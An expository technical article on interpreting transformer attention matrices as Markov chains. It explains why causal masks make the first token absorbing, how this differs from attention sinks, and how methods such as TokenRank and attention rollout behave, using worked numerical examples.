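# Attention sinks and causal masks when attention is read as a Markov chain

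## Attention matrices as transition matrices

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which a step called attention moves information from one part of a text to another. For each word, attention gives a weight to every word it can draw on. These weights are never negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. The whole table of weights can then be read as the rules of a random walk from word to word, in which each next word is chosen at random according to the current word's weights. This kind of walk is called a Markov chain. Researchers have used this reading to score the importance of words, on the idea that the model relies on the words where the walk often ends up.

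In models that generate text from left to right, two effects complicate reading attention as a Markov chain. The first position can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves, whatever the model has learned. The first position usually also holds an attention sink, a token that receives much attention from many others while contributing little content. Both effects raise the first position's score, so they are easy to confuse.

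### What an attention head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which carries no text, at position 1. The model then revises the vectors layer by layer. The base transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers, and each of its attention layers ran eight attention heads in parallel.

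From each token's current vector, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key, divided by the square root of the length of those vectors, gives a score s_ij. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, so position i receives A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_in v_n. The weights A_ij form the head's attention matrix A, with one row per query position and one column per key position.

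Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their total, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Each row is therefore a probability distribution over positions, whether or not the model has been trained. Suppose the query at position 3 has scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by their total of 10 gives weights of about .7, .2 and .1. The columns don't have to sum to one. A column's sum is the total attention that one token receives, which can be anywhere between 0 and n for n tokens.

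A model that predicts each token from the ones before it must not see later tokens, so a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues set the forbidden scores to −∞ before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight because exp(−∞) is 0. Suppose the exponentials of position 3's scores are 7, 2 and 1 for positions 1 to 3, and 10 for position 4. Masking before the softmax gives the row .7, .2, .1, 0. Masking afterwards gives .35, .1, .05, 0, because position 4 has already doubled the denominator. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) warns against masking afterwards because the later token then affects every weight. The row would also sum to one half, so it could not be read as probabilities. With the mask applied before the softmax, A is lower-triangular, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*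 (2026) expresses as the condition that A_ij can be positive only when j ≤ i.

The head's output passes through one more learned matrix, and the layer adds the result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network, called an MLP, which works on each position separately and adds its output too. Every position therefore has a residual path, a direct route up through the model that bypasses attention.

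Elhage and colleagues also point out that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. The attention matrix A determines only the first, and the value and output matrices determine the second. A large attention weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero therefore moves almost nothing, and any score computed from A alone fails to account for this.

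### Markov chains in two states

A Markov chain moves among a set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The entry P_ij of its transition matrix P is the probability of moving from state i to state j, so every row sums to one.

*Frog in a lily pond* (Leskelä, 2012) uses a standard textbook example of a frog that lives on two lily pads. Each day, the frog jumps west with probability p = .2 if it is on the east pad, and east with probability q = .1 if it is on the west pad. The transition matrix P therefore has rows (.8, .2) for east and (.1, .9) for west. If a row of two probabilities describes where the frog is on one day, multiplying that row by P gives the next day's row. For a frog that starts on the east pad, the row is (1, 0), then (.8, .2), then (.66, .34), and over the following weeks it approaches (1/3, 2/3).

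This limit is the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that one more step leaves it unchanged. For the first pad, 1/3 × .8 + 2/3 × .1 = 1/3. The chain is also irreducible, meaning that the frog can get from either pad to the other, and an irreducible chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution. The chain converges to that distribution from every start only if it is also not locked into a cycle. If p and q were both 1, the frog would switch pads every day and its distribution would alternate forever between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although (1/2, 1/2) would still be stationary.

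When q is zero, the frog still jumps west but never returns. The west pad is then an absorbing state, which the walk never leaves after entering. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the condition as p_ii = 1. The east pad is transient, meaning that the frog spends only finitely many days there before leaving for good. The chain is no longer irreducible, and its only stationary distribution is (0, 1) for any p > 0. The value of p affects only how fast the chain converges to that distribution. With p = .2, a frog that starts in the east spends five days there on average, counting the first, and is still there after twenty days with a probability of about .01.

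### The attention chain and a four-token example

An attention matrix meets every requirement for a transition matrix. The attention chain is the random walk that steps from query position i to key position j with probability A_ij. Information moves in the opposite direction, because position i receives the value vector of position j, so the walk goes from a token to the tokens whose value vectors it received. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) models generated text as a Markov chain whose states are vocabulary items. That chain differs from the attention chain, which moves among the positions of a fixed input and generates no text.

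Take an input of four tokens with the BOS token at position 1, and suppose that one causal head has the following weights, made up for illustration:

| Query position | Key 1 (BOS) | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .8 | .2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .7 | .2 | .1 | 0 |
| 4 | .6 | .1 | .2 | .1 |
| **Column sum** | **3.1** | **.5** | **.3** | **.1** |

The column sums add up to 4 because each of the four rows sums to 1. Position 1 receives 3.1 of the 4 units of attention. One unit comes from position 1 itself, since the mask allows the BOS token to attend only to itself, and the other 2.1 come from later positions, which can also attend to other tokens.

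### One matrix, applied again and again

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, run the walk on a single attention matrix, usually from an image model, for any number of steps. They call each step a bounce. Several existing operations on attention matrices are equivalent to one bounce from different starting points.

The simplest operation is to select a row. Row 4, (.6, .1, .2, .1), shows where position 4 attends. In the chain, it is the distribution of a walker that starts at position 4 and takes one step. Summing the columns also corresponds to one step, but from a uniform start. One step from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) gives (.775, .125, .075, .025), which is the column sums divided by four and so ranks the positions in the same order.

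A second bounce adds indirect attention. From position 4, the walker can reach position 1 in two steps by four routes: go to 1 and stay there (.6 × 1), go through 2 (.1 × .8), go through 3 (.2 × .7), or stay on 4 and then go to 1 (.1 × .6). The total is .88. Doing the same sum for every position gives (.88, .07, .04, .01), which is row 4 of A². After a third bounce, the row is (.97, .023, .006, .001).

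Erel and colleagues argue for the extra steps by analogy to web pages. The number of links to a page is a poor guide to its importance because some links come from pages that nobody visits. A column sum likewise counts attention from every position equally. In their five-state example, state 0 receives the most direct attention and so has the highest column sum, but it passes most of its own attention to state 3, which passes most of its own to state 4. A long enough walk ranks state 4 highest.

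Letting the number of bounces go to infinity gives the stationary distribution of a single attention matrix, which they call TokenRank when they use it to score token importance. An attention matrix may not be irreducible, and in that case they recommend first adding the random restarts of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The TokenRank entry below is the limit without restarts.

| Operation | Start | Steps | Result for the example |
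|---|---|---|---|
| Select row 4 | Position 4 | 1 | (.6, .1, .2, .1) |
| Column sum, divided by 4 | Uniform | 1 | (.775, .125, .075, .025) |
| Two bounces from position 4 | Position 4 | 2 | (.88, .07, .04, .01) |
| TokenRank | Any | No limit | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The last line has lost everything that distinguished positions 2, 3 and 4, because position 1 is absorbing.

The model never computes this walk. For a given input, a head computes A once and multiplies the value vectors by it once. It never computes A², and the next layer forms new queries and keys, and hence a different matrix. When the walker goes from position 4 to position 3 and then to position 1 within one matrix, no information follows that two-step path. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention implements only direct influence. Applying the matrix repeatedly is an analyst's way of summarising a pattern of weights, which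 may still be useful, but that has to be shown separately.

### One matrix per layer

The older way to build a walk from attention uses each layer's matrix once, in order. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces attention weights back to the input. By the upper layers, the vector at position 3 is a mixture of many tokens, so a high weight on position 3 there is weak evidence of attention to the token that entered the model at that position. The weight of a path through the layers is the product of the attention weights along it, and the rollout from a position at the top to a token at the bottom is the sum of the weights of all paths that join them. Multiplying the layers' matrices computes this sum.

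They also allowed for the residual path. If a layer adds the attention output to what was already there, the new vectors are (I + A) times the old ones, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it is. Halving restores rows that sum to one, so each layer contributes ½I + ½A. One can write the mixture more generally as (1−λ)I + λA, where the mixing weight λ is the share given to attention, and standard rollout sets λ to one half. For a model with L layers the rollout matrix is

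R = (½I + ½A_L) × … × (½I + ½A_2) × (½I + ½A_1)

where A_1, A_2 and so on are now the attention matrices of whole layers, each of them usually the average over the layer's heads. Averaging does no harm to the probabilities, because an average of rows that sum to one also sums to one.

The product R is also a transition matrix. A lemma in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) states that multiplying two matrices whose rows sum to one gives another such matrix, and that the product is triangular if both matrices are. So R_ij is the probability that a walker who starts at position i in the top layer and takes one step down through each layer, using that layer's mixed matrix, ends at input token j. In a causal model, each layer's mixed matrix is lower-triangular, so R is too.

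If both layers of a two-layer model have the four-token matrix above, mixing with the identity changes row 4 to (.3, .05, .1, .55) and the first column to 1, .4, .35, .3. The rollout from position 4 to the BOS token is then .3 × 1 + .05 × .4 + .1 × .35 + .55 × .3 = .52, compared with .88 for two bounces on the unmixed matrix.

Rollout is closer to the model's computation than repeated bounces are, because the model really does apply the layers' matrices one after another. A short calculation shows how much closer. Leave out the MLPs and the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, and give each layer one head. Let X be the input vectors, one per row, and let W_1 and W_2 be the combined value and output matrices of the two layers. Then the second layer's output is

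X + A_1 X W_1 + A_2 X W_2 + A_2 A_1 X W_1 W_2

Replacing W_1 and W_2 with the identity gives (I + A_2)(I + A_1)X, which is four times RX. Rollout therefore treats every head as copying the vectors it reads unchanged. A head that shrinks those vectors or reverses their sign gets the same rollout as one that copies them.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, define rollout in the same way and rank input variables by the column sums of R. Because rollout omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLPs, they use the scores as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as causal effects or faithful attributions of the model's prediction.

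Abnar and Zuidema analysed only transformers without a causal mask. They warned that when a mask hides future tokens, attention is naturally weighted toward the start of the sequence, and rollout will be biased toward the initial tokens. They recommended normalising for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout to such a model.

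## Why a causal mask makes the first position absorbing

The made-up weights in the four-token example gave a TokenRank of (1, 0, 0, 0), but any other weights would have given the same result. On a single causal attention matrix, a long enough walk always ends at position 1, for every text and every head, trained or untrained.

### The proof

Position 1 can attend only to its own key. The softmax therefore divides exp(s_11) by itself and gives a weight of exactly 1, whatever the score is. Marcotte and Bruna (2026) conclude in *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks* that, in a network made only of causal attention layers, each layer multiplies the first token's vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. So if one text's first vector starts as the sum of two other texts' first vectors, it is still their sum after any number of layers. Full transformers also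 have MLPs, which can break this relation, but attention still never brings anything from other tokens into the first one, as Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*.

The later rows depend on the text and the learned weights, but they all give position 1 a positive weight, because the exponential of a finite score is never zero. Let m be the smallest weight that any of these rows gives position 1. From any of positions 2 to n, the walk moves to position 1 with probability at least m, so the chance that it is still outside position 1 after t steps is at most (1 − m)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Positions 2 to n are therefore transient. In the four-token matrix, m is .6, so the chance after three steps is at most .4³ = .064. For a walk that starts at position 4, it is .03.

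That leaves the stationary distribution. If π_1 to π_4 are its entries, one more step must leave each of them unchanged, which gives one equation per column. For the four-token matrix, it is easiest to start with the last column:

- π_4 = .1π_4, so π_4 = 0
- π_3 = .1π_3 + .2π_4, so π_3 = 0
- π_2 = .2π_2 + .2π_3 + .1π_4, so π_2 = 0

The entries sum to one, so π_1 = 1. The same elimination works for a causal matrix of any size. Each position j after the first gives some weight to position 1, so its weight on itself, A_jj, is below 1. Once the entries of π for all later positions are zero, the equation for position j reduces to π_j = A_jj π_j, so π_j = 0.

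This holds even when the head does not favour the first token. If every later position gives position 1 a weight of only 0.01, a walk starting from any of them takes 100 steps on average to reach position 1, but TokenRank is still 1 for the first position and 0 for all the others.

A causal matrix for two or more tokens is never irreducible, because no step leads out of position 1. Its stationary distribution is still unique, but it is useless as an importance score because it is identical for every input of a given length.

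### Eigenvalues and the speed of convergence

How fast the walk loses information about the other tokens depends on the matrix's eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of A if some nonzero row vector v satisfies vA = λv, so that each step of the walk multiplies v by λ. A stationary distribution is such a vector with an eigenvalue of 1. Components with eigenvalues smaller than 1 shrink at every step. Of these, the one with the second-largest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly, so it determines the long-run rate.

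Finding eigenvalues usually takes some work, but for a triangular matrix they can be read off. They are the values of λ that make the determinant of A − λI zero, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries:

det(A − λI) = (1 − λ)(A_22 − λ) … (A_nn − λ)

The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are therefore the weights that positions give to themselves. For the four-token matrix, they are 1, .2, .1 and .1. A walk that starts at position 4 has a .4 chance of still being outside position 1 after one step, and the chance falls to .12, .03 and .0068 after two, three and four steps. The ratio of each chance to the one before it falls from .3 to .25 to .23, approaching the second-largest eigenvalue, .2.

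An appendix to *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* uses eigenvalues to prove a result similar to absorption. In a simplified model with the same causal attention matrix in every layer, the last token's output comes to depend only on the first input token as the number of layers grows without limit. The row vector (1, 0, …, 0) appears in the proof as the eigenvector for eigenvalue 1. The proof also treats the matrix as diagonalisable, meaning that it has n independent eigenvectors, but this doesn't always follow from the stated assumptions, as the paper claims. The four-token matrix satisfies the assumption about attention weights, which is that every row after the first has at least two nonzero entries, but its eigenvalue .1 occurs twice and has only one independent eigenvector. The conclusion still holds because the bound (1 − m)^t doesn't require eigenvectors.

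### Scores built on eigenvalues

Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat a language model's attention matrices as Markov chains and try to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Their scores are the eigenvalues of each head's Laplacian, a matrix that graph theorists use to find bottlenecks. On questions from TriviaQA, they tested whether each head's ten largest eigenvalues differed between hallucinated and other answers. The differences were often more statistically significant than those for an older measure, AttentionScore.

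*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) later showed what these eigenvalues are. 

As that later paper points out, the Laplacian of a causal head is also lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is a position's sink score, which measures the attention it receives, minus the weight it gives itself. AttentionScore is based on the logarithm of the attention matrix's determinant, which for a causal head is the sum of the logarithms of the self-attention weights. Both measures may help a detector, and the Laplacian may do better because it also includes attention received. But neither can find a bottleneck that doesn't already show in the self-attention weights or the attention received.

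The same problem affects a proposal by Erel and colleagues to weight each head by its second eigenvalue, instead of equally, when averaging heads. They reason that a large second eigenvalue indicates groups of tokens that attend to one another and hold the walk for a long time. For one head of an image model, the second eigenvalue was .44 for a real image and .16 for random pixels. The gains from the weighting were mostly small. It raised accuracy from 84.00% to 84.12% in an image segmentation test. For classifiers trained on TokenRank vectors, it raised accuracy from 71.62% to 72.36% with the image model DINOv2 and made no difference with another, CLIP.

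Without a causal mask, the reasoning behind the weighting is sound. For example, suppose four tokens form two pairs, and each token gives a weight of .45 to itself, .45 to its partner and .05 to each token in the other pair. The second eigenvalue is .8, although no token gives itself more than .45, because the walk tends to stay within a pair. In a causal head, two tokens can never attend to each other, since the earlier one can't attend to the later one. A walk that leaves a position therefore never returns to it, and only the position's weight on itself can keep the walk there.

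The second eigenvalue of a causal head is therefore the largest diagonal entry after position 1. If position 2's attention to itself in the four-token matrix were .9 instead of .2, the second eigenvalue would rise from .2 to .9 and the head's weight before normalisation would be 4.5 times as large, even with rows 3 and 4 unchanged.

### How long the walk takes

A head that spreads its attention evenly has no preference for any token, so it shows what the mask does by itself. Position i can see i positions and gives each of them a weight of 1/i. Let T_i be the average number of steps that a walk from position i needs to reach position 1, with T_1 = 0. The walk takes one step and then continues from a position chosen evenly from 1 to i, so

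T_i = 1 + (T_1 + T_2 + … + T_i) / i

For position 2 this gives T_2 = 1 + T_2/2, and hence T_2 = 2. For later positions, multiply the equation by i and subtract the corresponding equation for position i − 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

T_i = T_(i−1) + 1/(i − 1)

Adding up these increments gives T_i = 1 + H_(i−1), where H_k is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. Reaching position 1 therefore takes an average of 2 steps from position 2, 2.5 from position 3 and 2.83 from position 4. The times in the four-token example are shorter, at 1.25, 1.39 and 1.56, because its later positions give most of their attention to position 1.

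Harmonic numbers grow about as fast as the natural logarithm, so the walk reaches position 1 quickly even in long texts. From position 1,024 it takes about 8.5 steps on average, although that position gives position 1 less than a thousandth of its attention. From position 1,000,000 it takes about 15.4. The walk is this fast because each step lands, on average, about halfway back to the start. The average number of steps grows slowly with length, but the second eigenvalue stays at 1/2 for any text of two or more tokens, because position 2 always gives half its attention to itself.

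### Running the walk backwards

Since the forward walk always ends at the first token, one might try the other direction. Erel and colleagues define a second TokenRank for outgoing attention, meant to find hubs, the tokens from which attention flows out. They divide each column of A by its sum and then transpose the matrix, so that the walk steps from a key to one of the queries that attended to it. For the four-token matrix, this gives the following transition probabilities:

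| From key | To query 1 | To query 2 | To query 3 | To query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | .32 | .26 | .23 | .19 |
| 2 | 0 | .40 | .40 | .20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | .33 | .67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now position 4 is absorbing. The mask stops earlier tokens from attending to the last one, so the last column of A has a single nonzero entry, which becomes 1 when divided by the column sum. Every earlier position has a positive probability of stepping to the last one, so the argument for the forward walk applies with the order reversed. The outgoing TokenRank is (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives the entire score to the token that received only .1 of the 4 units of attention. If the model generates a fifth token, the entire score will move to that token.

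A few backward steps can still be informative. Erel and colleagues got their best segmentation results on an image model with two such steps. A third step lowered mean average precision, a measure of segmentation quality, from 94.3 to 89.8. They attribute the drop to the walk's tendency to settle on hubs, which in images are usually background.

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a chain with this triangular shape in *Maintaining Informative Coherence*. Their walk runs forward through the text to an absorbing last token, with probabilities taken from the model's predictions instead of its attention weights. Since the walk always ends at the last token, they score each token by how likely the walk is to visit it on the way, and they count tokens that are hard to reach as more informative.

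### When the premises fail

The proof assumes that every later position gives some weight to position 1. This holds in exact arithmetic because, as Lee notes, softmax never gives a visible token zero weight, however long the input. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a score about 104 below the largest in its row produces an exponential too small to represent, so the weight rounds to zero. Masks that hide early tokens from later ones also produce exact zeros.

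Most such zeros don't change the result. If row 4 of the example were (0, .3, .5, .2), a walk from position 4 couldn't step directly to position 1, but it would still get there through position 2 or 3. The result fails only if some later position has a weight of exactly 1 on itself. If row 3 were (0, 0, 1, 0) and the other rows kept their original values, position 3 would also be absorbing, and any mixture of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) would be stationary. Where a walk ends would then depend on where it starts. A walk from position 2 would always end at position 1, while a walk from position 4 would end at position 3 with probability .2/.9, or about .22.

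Masking after the softmax can leave rows that sum to less than one, which causes a different failure. If position 1's row had a weight of .9 on itself and zero elsewhere, a walk there would disappear with probability .1 at each step. About 12% of the probability would remain after 20 steps, and no distribution over the tokens would be stationary.

Bidirectional attention has no absorbing state because every token attends to every other. All the weights are positive, so the walk can reach any position from any other, and the stationary distribution gives every token a positive score. Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on vision models with bidirectional attention, so their results are not evidence that it works on causal heads.

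Changing only the first row of the example gives a stationary distribution that ranks all four tokens. If row 1 becomes (.4, .3, .2, .1), as if the BOS token could attend to the whole text, the stationary distribution is approximately (.55, .25, .14, .06). Position 1 still comes first because the later positions give it most of their attention.

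## Attention sinks are not the same as absorbing states

A position is absorbing or not depending on its own row of the attention matrix, while an attention sink is identified by its column and by how little it contributes to the outputs of the tokens that attend to it. The first position of a causal language model usually has both properties, but either can occur without the other.

### What counts as a sink

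Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, after finding that language models give much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives exceptionally high attention but carries little information. If a story names its main character once and afterwards uses only "she", later tokens may attend heavily to the name, but the name is not a sink because the model needs it to work out who "she" is. The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token carries no text, yet it often receives most of a head's attention.

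Sinks also form away from the start of a text. Su and colleagues list delimiters and words with little meaning among the sinks of generative language models. In BERT, a language model with bidirectional attention, the sinks are markers that separate sentences or stand for the whole input. In vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, the sinks are often patches of plain background.

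The second mark is harder to measure than the first, and most measures omit it. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) omit it deliberately, because some of the heavily attended tokens they found in image models pass on substantial information.

### Measures of received attention

The simplest measure is a token's column sum in the attention matrix. Su and colleagues give a version in which a token is a sink if its column sum is more than τ times the average. Every row sums to 1, so the average column sum is always 1, and the rule just compares the column sum with τ. They mention that earlier work used a τ of 1,000. A column sum cannot exceed the number of tokens, so no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could contain a sink by that standard.

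Column sums also favour early tokens in a causal model, because more queries can see them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, correct for this by dividing each column sum by the number of queries that can see the token. For n tokens, position k's score is

(A_kk + A_(k+1)k + … + A_nk) / (n − k + 1)

The table applies both measures to the four-token example and to a head that spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens.

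| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that can see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Column sum, four-token example | 3.1 | .5 | .3 | .1 |
| Average weight, four-token example | .78 | .17 | .15 | .10 |
| Column sum, even head | 2.08 | 1.08 | .58 | .25 |
| Average weight, even head | .52 | .36 | .29 | .25 |

The correction is only partial. In the even head, position 1 still gets an average weight twice that of position 4. Early queries can attend to only a few tokens, all of them early, so each of those tokens gets a large weight. The extreme case is position 1, which can attend only to itself and so gives itself a weight of 1.

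Gu and colleagues count a head as having a first-token sink if position 1's average weight is above .3, and they score a whole model by the percentage of its heads that pass this threshold. The even head would pass on any text of nine tokens or fewer. On 64 tokens, the length they use for their comparisons, its average weight on position 1 is only .07, so the bias of the mask alone is far too small to pass.

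Fesser and colleagues use a stricter definition alongside an average. A token is an ε-sink for a chosen set of queries if every one of them gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε. In the four-token example, positions 2 to 4 give position 1 weights of .8, .7 and .6, so position 1 is an ε-sink for those queries only if ε is at least .4. A single query that attends elsewhere can disqualify a token under this definition, whereas a head can pass the threshold of .3 even if many queries give the first token almost no weight.

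### How common sinks are

By the 64-token measure, most heads in the widely used models that Gu and colleagues tested have a sink on the first token. They fed each model natural text, random tokens, and one random token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B Base | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
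| LLaMA3-8B Base | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The subject of the text made almost no difference to the sinks, and neither did the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model. LLaMA3-8B had sinks in 98.9% of its heads after that training. Even Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, had some. Su and colleagues cite a related finding that, in LLaMA and other common models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

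The first token is still a sink when the tokens are random, so it does not attract attention because of its meaning. Its position is not enough either, because attention disperses in Mistral and LLaMA when the same token is repeated. These models encode position only through the distance between a query and a key, so identical tokens start with identical vectors. Any weighted average of identical value vectors is the same vector, so the tokens stay identical in every layer. Gu and colleagues prove this and conclude that attention disperses because every token has the features of a sink. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its repeated tokens are not identical, and most of its heads keep their sinks.

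The mask was the same for all three kinds of text. On the repeated tokens, position 1 was still absorbing in every head of Mistral and LLaMA, although none of those heads had a sink there.

### Walks that can leave the sink

The long-run share of a sink depends on how easily the walk gets out again. Group all the other tokens into one state, and let s be the chance that a walk outside the sink enters it at the next step. Let q be the chance that a walk at the sink leaves. If π is the sink's share of the stationary distribution, the probability that enters in one step must equal the probability that leaves:

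(1 − π)s = πq, so π = s / (s + q)

This is the frog's two-pad chain again. If the west pad is the sink, then s = 0.2 and q = 0.1, so the west pad's share is 2/3.

The formula is exact when every other token gives the sink the same weight. Otherwise s is an average over those tokens, weighted by how much time the walk spends at each. In the bidirectional version of the four-token example, where the BOS token's row was (.4, .3, .2, .1), q is .6 and the weighted average s is .74, so the formula gives .74/1.34 = .55, the same share as before.

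Suppose a sink has s = .6 and q = .5, so its stationary share is .6/1.1, or .55. Raising s to .9 increases the share to .64. Lowering q to .1 instead increases it to .86, although the other tokens give the sink no more attention than before. A token that receives all the attention of every other token has a share of only 1/2 if it gives none to itself. The stationary share therefore does not measure a sink's strength, because it also depends on what the sink attends to, which is not part of the definition of a sink.

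A causal mask sets q to zero for the first position, and the share becomes s/s = 1 for any s above zero.

| Token | s | q | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink in a bidirectional head | .6 | .5 | .55 |
| BOS sink in a causal head | .6 | 0 | 1 |
| First position of a causal head with no sink | .01 | 0 | 1 |
| Delimiter sink in the middle of a causal text | .6 from later tokens, 0 from earlier ones | .5 | 0 |

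The BOS sink receives 60 times as much attention as the other first position, but this affects only how soon the walk arrives. The walk reaches the BOS sink after about 1.7 steps on average and the other position after 100.

The delimiter receives as much attention from later tokens as the BOS sink does, but its long-run share of the walk is zero. It can attend to earlier tokens, so the walk eventually moves to one of them, and the causal mask prevents it from returning. With q = .5, a walk that reaches the delimiter spends two steps there on average.

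Gu and colleagues produced this kind of separation in models they trained, most with about 60 million parameters. They normally trained on chunks of ordinary text, but in one run they replaced the first two tokens of every chunk with random ones. The sink then moved to the second position, where it appeared in 14.1% of heads, compared with 2.0% for the first position. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every chunk, the sink always formed on that token. The causal mask was the same in all these models, so TokenRank would give the entire score to position 1 and nothing to the sink.

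Prefix language models also separate the two properties. In these models, the first few tokens can all attend to one another, and the causal mask applies only after them. The walk still ends up in the prefix and never leaves it, but no single position is absorbing. When Gu and colleagues trained such a model with a prefix of five tokens, each text had one sink, which could be any of the five. The sink's long-run share would depend on its own q, as in a bidirectional model.

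### Vision-transformer sinks as attractors

Some researchers describe bidirectional sinks as if they were nearly absorbing. In *ASAP*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the sink of a vision transformer a mass-accumulating attractor, a relaxed form of an absorbing state. They use the sink to find patches that show only background, which they merge to speed up image models.

They multiply the same mixed matrices as standard rollout, one layer at a time, until some column sum of the product exceeds 7. The sink is then the patch with the highest weight in the row of the classification token, an extra token from which the model predicts what the image shows. They count a patch as background if its row of the product is close to the sink's row, and they merge the patches with the closest rows into one token. Their product begins with the first layer's matrix, whereas standard rollout begins with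 the last, so the rows of their product are not the weights with which a layer draws on the input.

To justify the word "accumulating", Lee and colleagues assume that every token in every layer gives the sink a weight of at least 1/N + ε, where N is the number of tokens and ε is positive. Let C be the sink's column sum in the product so far, and let λ be the share given to attention. The column sums of the product add up to N, so the next layer's attention contributes at least N(1/N + ε) = 1 + Nε, and the new column sum is at least

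(1 − λ)C + λ(1 + Nε)

This is larger than C as long as C is below 1 + Nε. The sink is then certain to gain mass.

The argument does not guarantee that the column sum keeps growing once it exceeds 1 + Nε. Take four tokens and λ = ½, and suppose every token gives the sink a weight of .9 in the first layer and .4 in the second. The condition holds in both layers with ε = .15, so 1 + Nε = 1.6. The column sum starts at 1, rises to ½ × 1 + ½ × 3.6 = 2.3, and then falls to ½ × 2.3 + ½ × 1.6 = 1.95. *ASAP* states in its main text that a sink's mass keeps increasing once the sink has emerged, which is more than its appendix proves.

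The limit is also modest. If every token gives the sink at least 1/N + ε, the sink's column sum in a single layer's attention matrix is already at least 1 + Nε. The guarantee is therefore only that the product's column sum will approach a level that each layer's own attention has already reached. In a causal model, nothing leaves the first position, so its column sum in the same product can never fall, even without this condition, and it approaches N if later tokens keep giving it some minimum weight.

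Lee and colleagues say that their condition may fail in early layers and that it explains the accumulation without marking its exact limits. They measured the largest column sum in two vision transformers, DeiT-Base and CLIP ViT-Large. It stayed near 2 in the early layers and then rose sharply, passing 7 at about layer 8 in DeiT-Base and layer 12 in CLIP ViT-Large. A column sum of 7 is still small compared with that of an absorbing state. In DeiT-Base, which has 197 tokens, it gives a walk from a random token a 3.6% chance of being at the sink. In CLIP ViT-Large, which has 577 tokens, the chance is 1.2%.

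When the method merged background patches, DeiT-Base processed images 48% faster, and its accuracy on the ImageNet test fell only from 81.80% to 81.68%. When Lee and colleagues measured distances from a random token instead of the sink, accuracy fell to 77.64%. On LV-ViT-S, accuracy was 82.57% with the sink and 73.61% with a random token. Using only the attention matrix of the layer where the sink emerged, instead of the product over layers, gave 79.43% on DeiT-Base.

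These comparisons support using the sink as a landmark and combining several layers to find which patches resemble it. They don't test whether the sink behaves like an absorbing state, since a landmark only has to lie in the background. Where an image has little background, the sink has to form on the object. For the 10% of images with the least background, merging lowered accuracy by 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.14 over all images in the same evaluation.

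### Does the causal mask cause sinks?

The causal mask makes the first position absorbing, and the sink usually forms there, which suggests that the mask may also cause the sink. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the mask as a graph and call a token a center node if every other token can attend to it directly or through intermediate tokens. Under a causal mask, only the first token is a center node. They prove that in attention-only networks the first token's total weight over many layers approaches 1, and they connect sinks to its role as the center node. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, goes further, saying that sinks are "forced by geometry before they are utilized by the optimizer".

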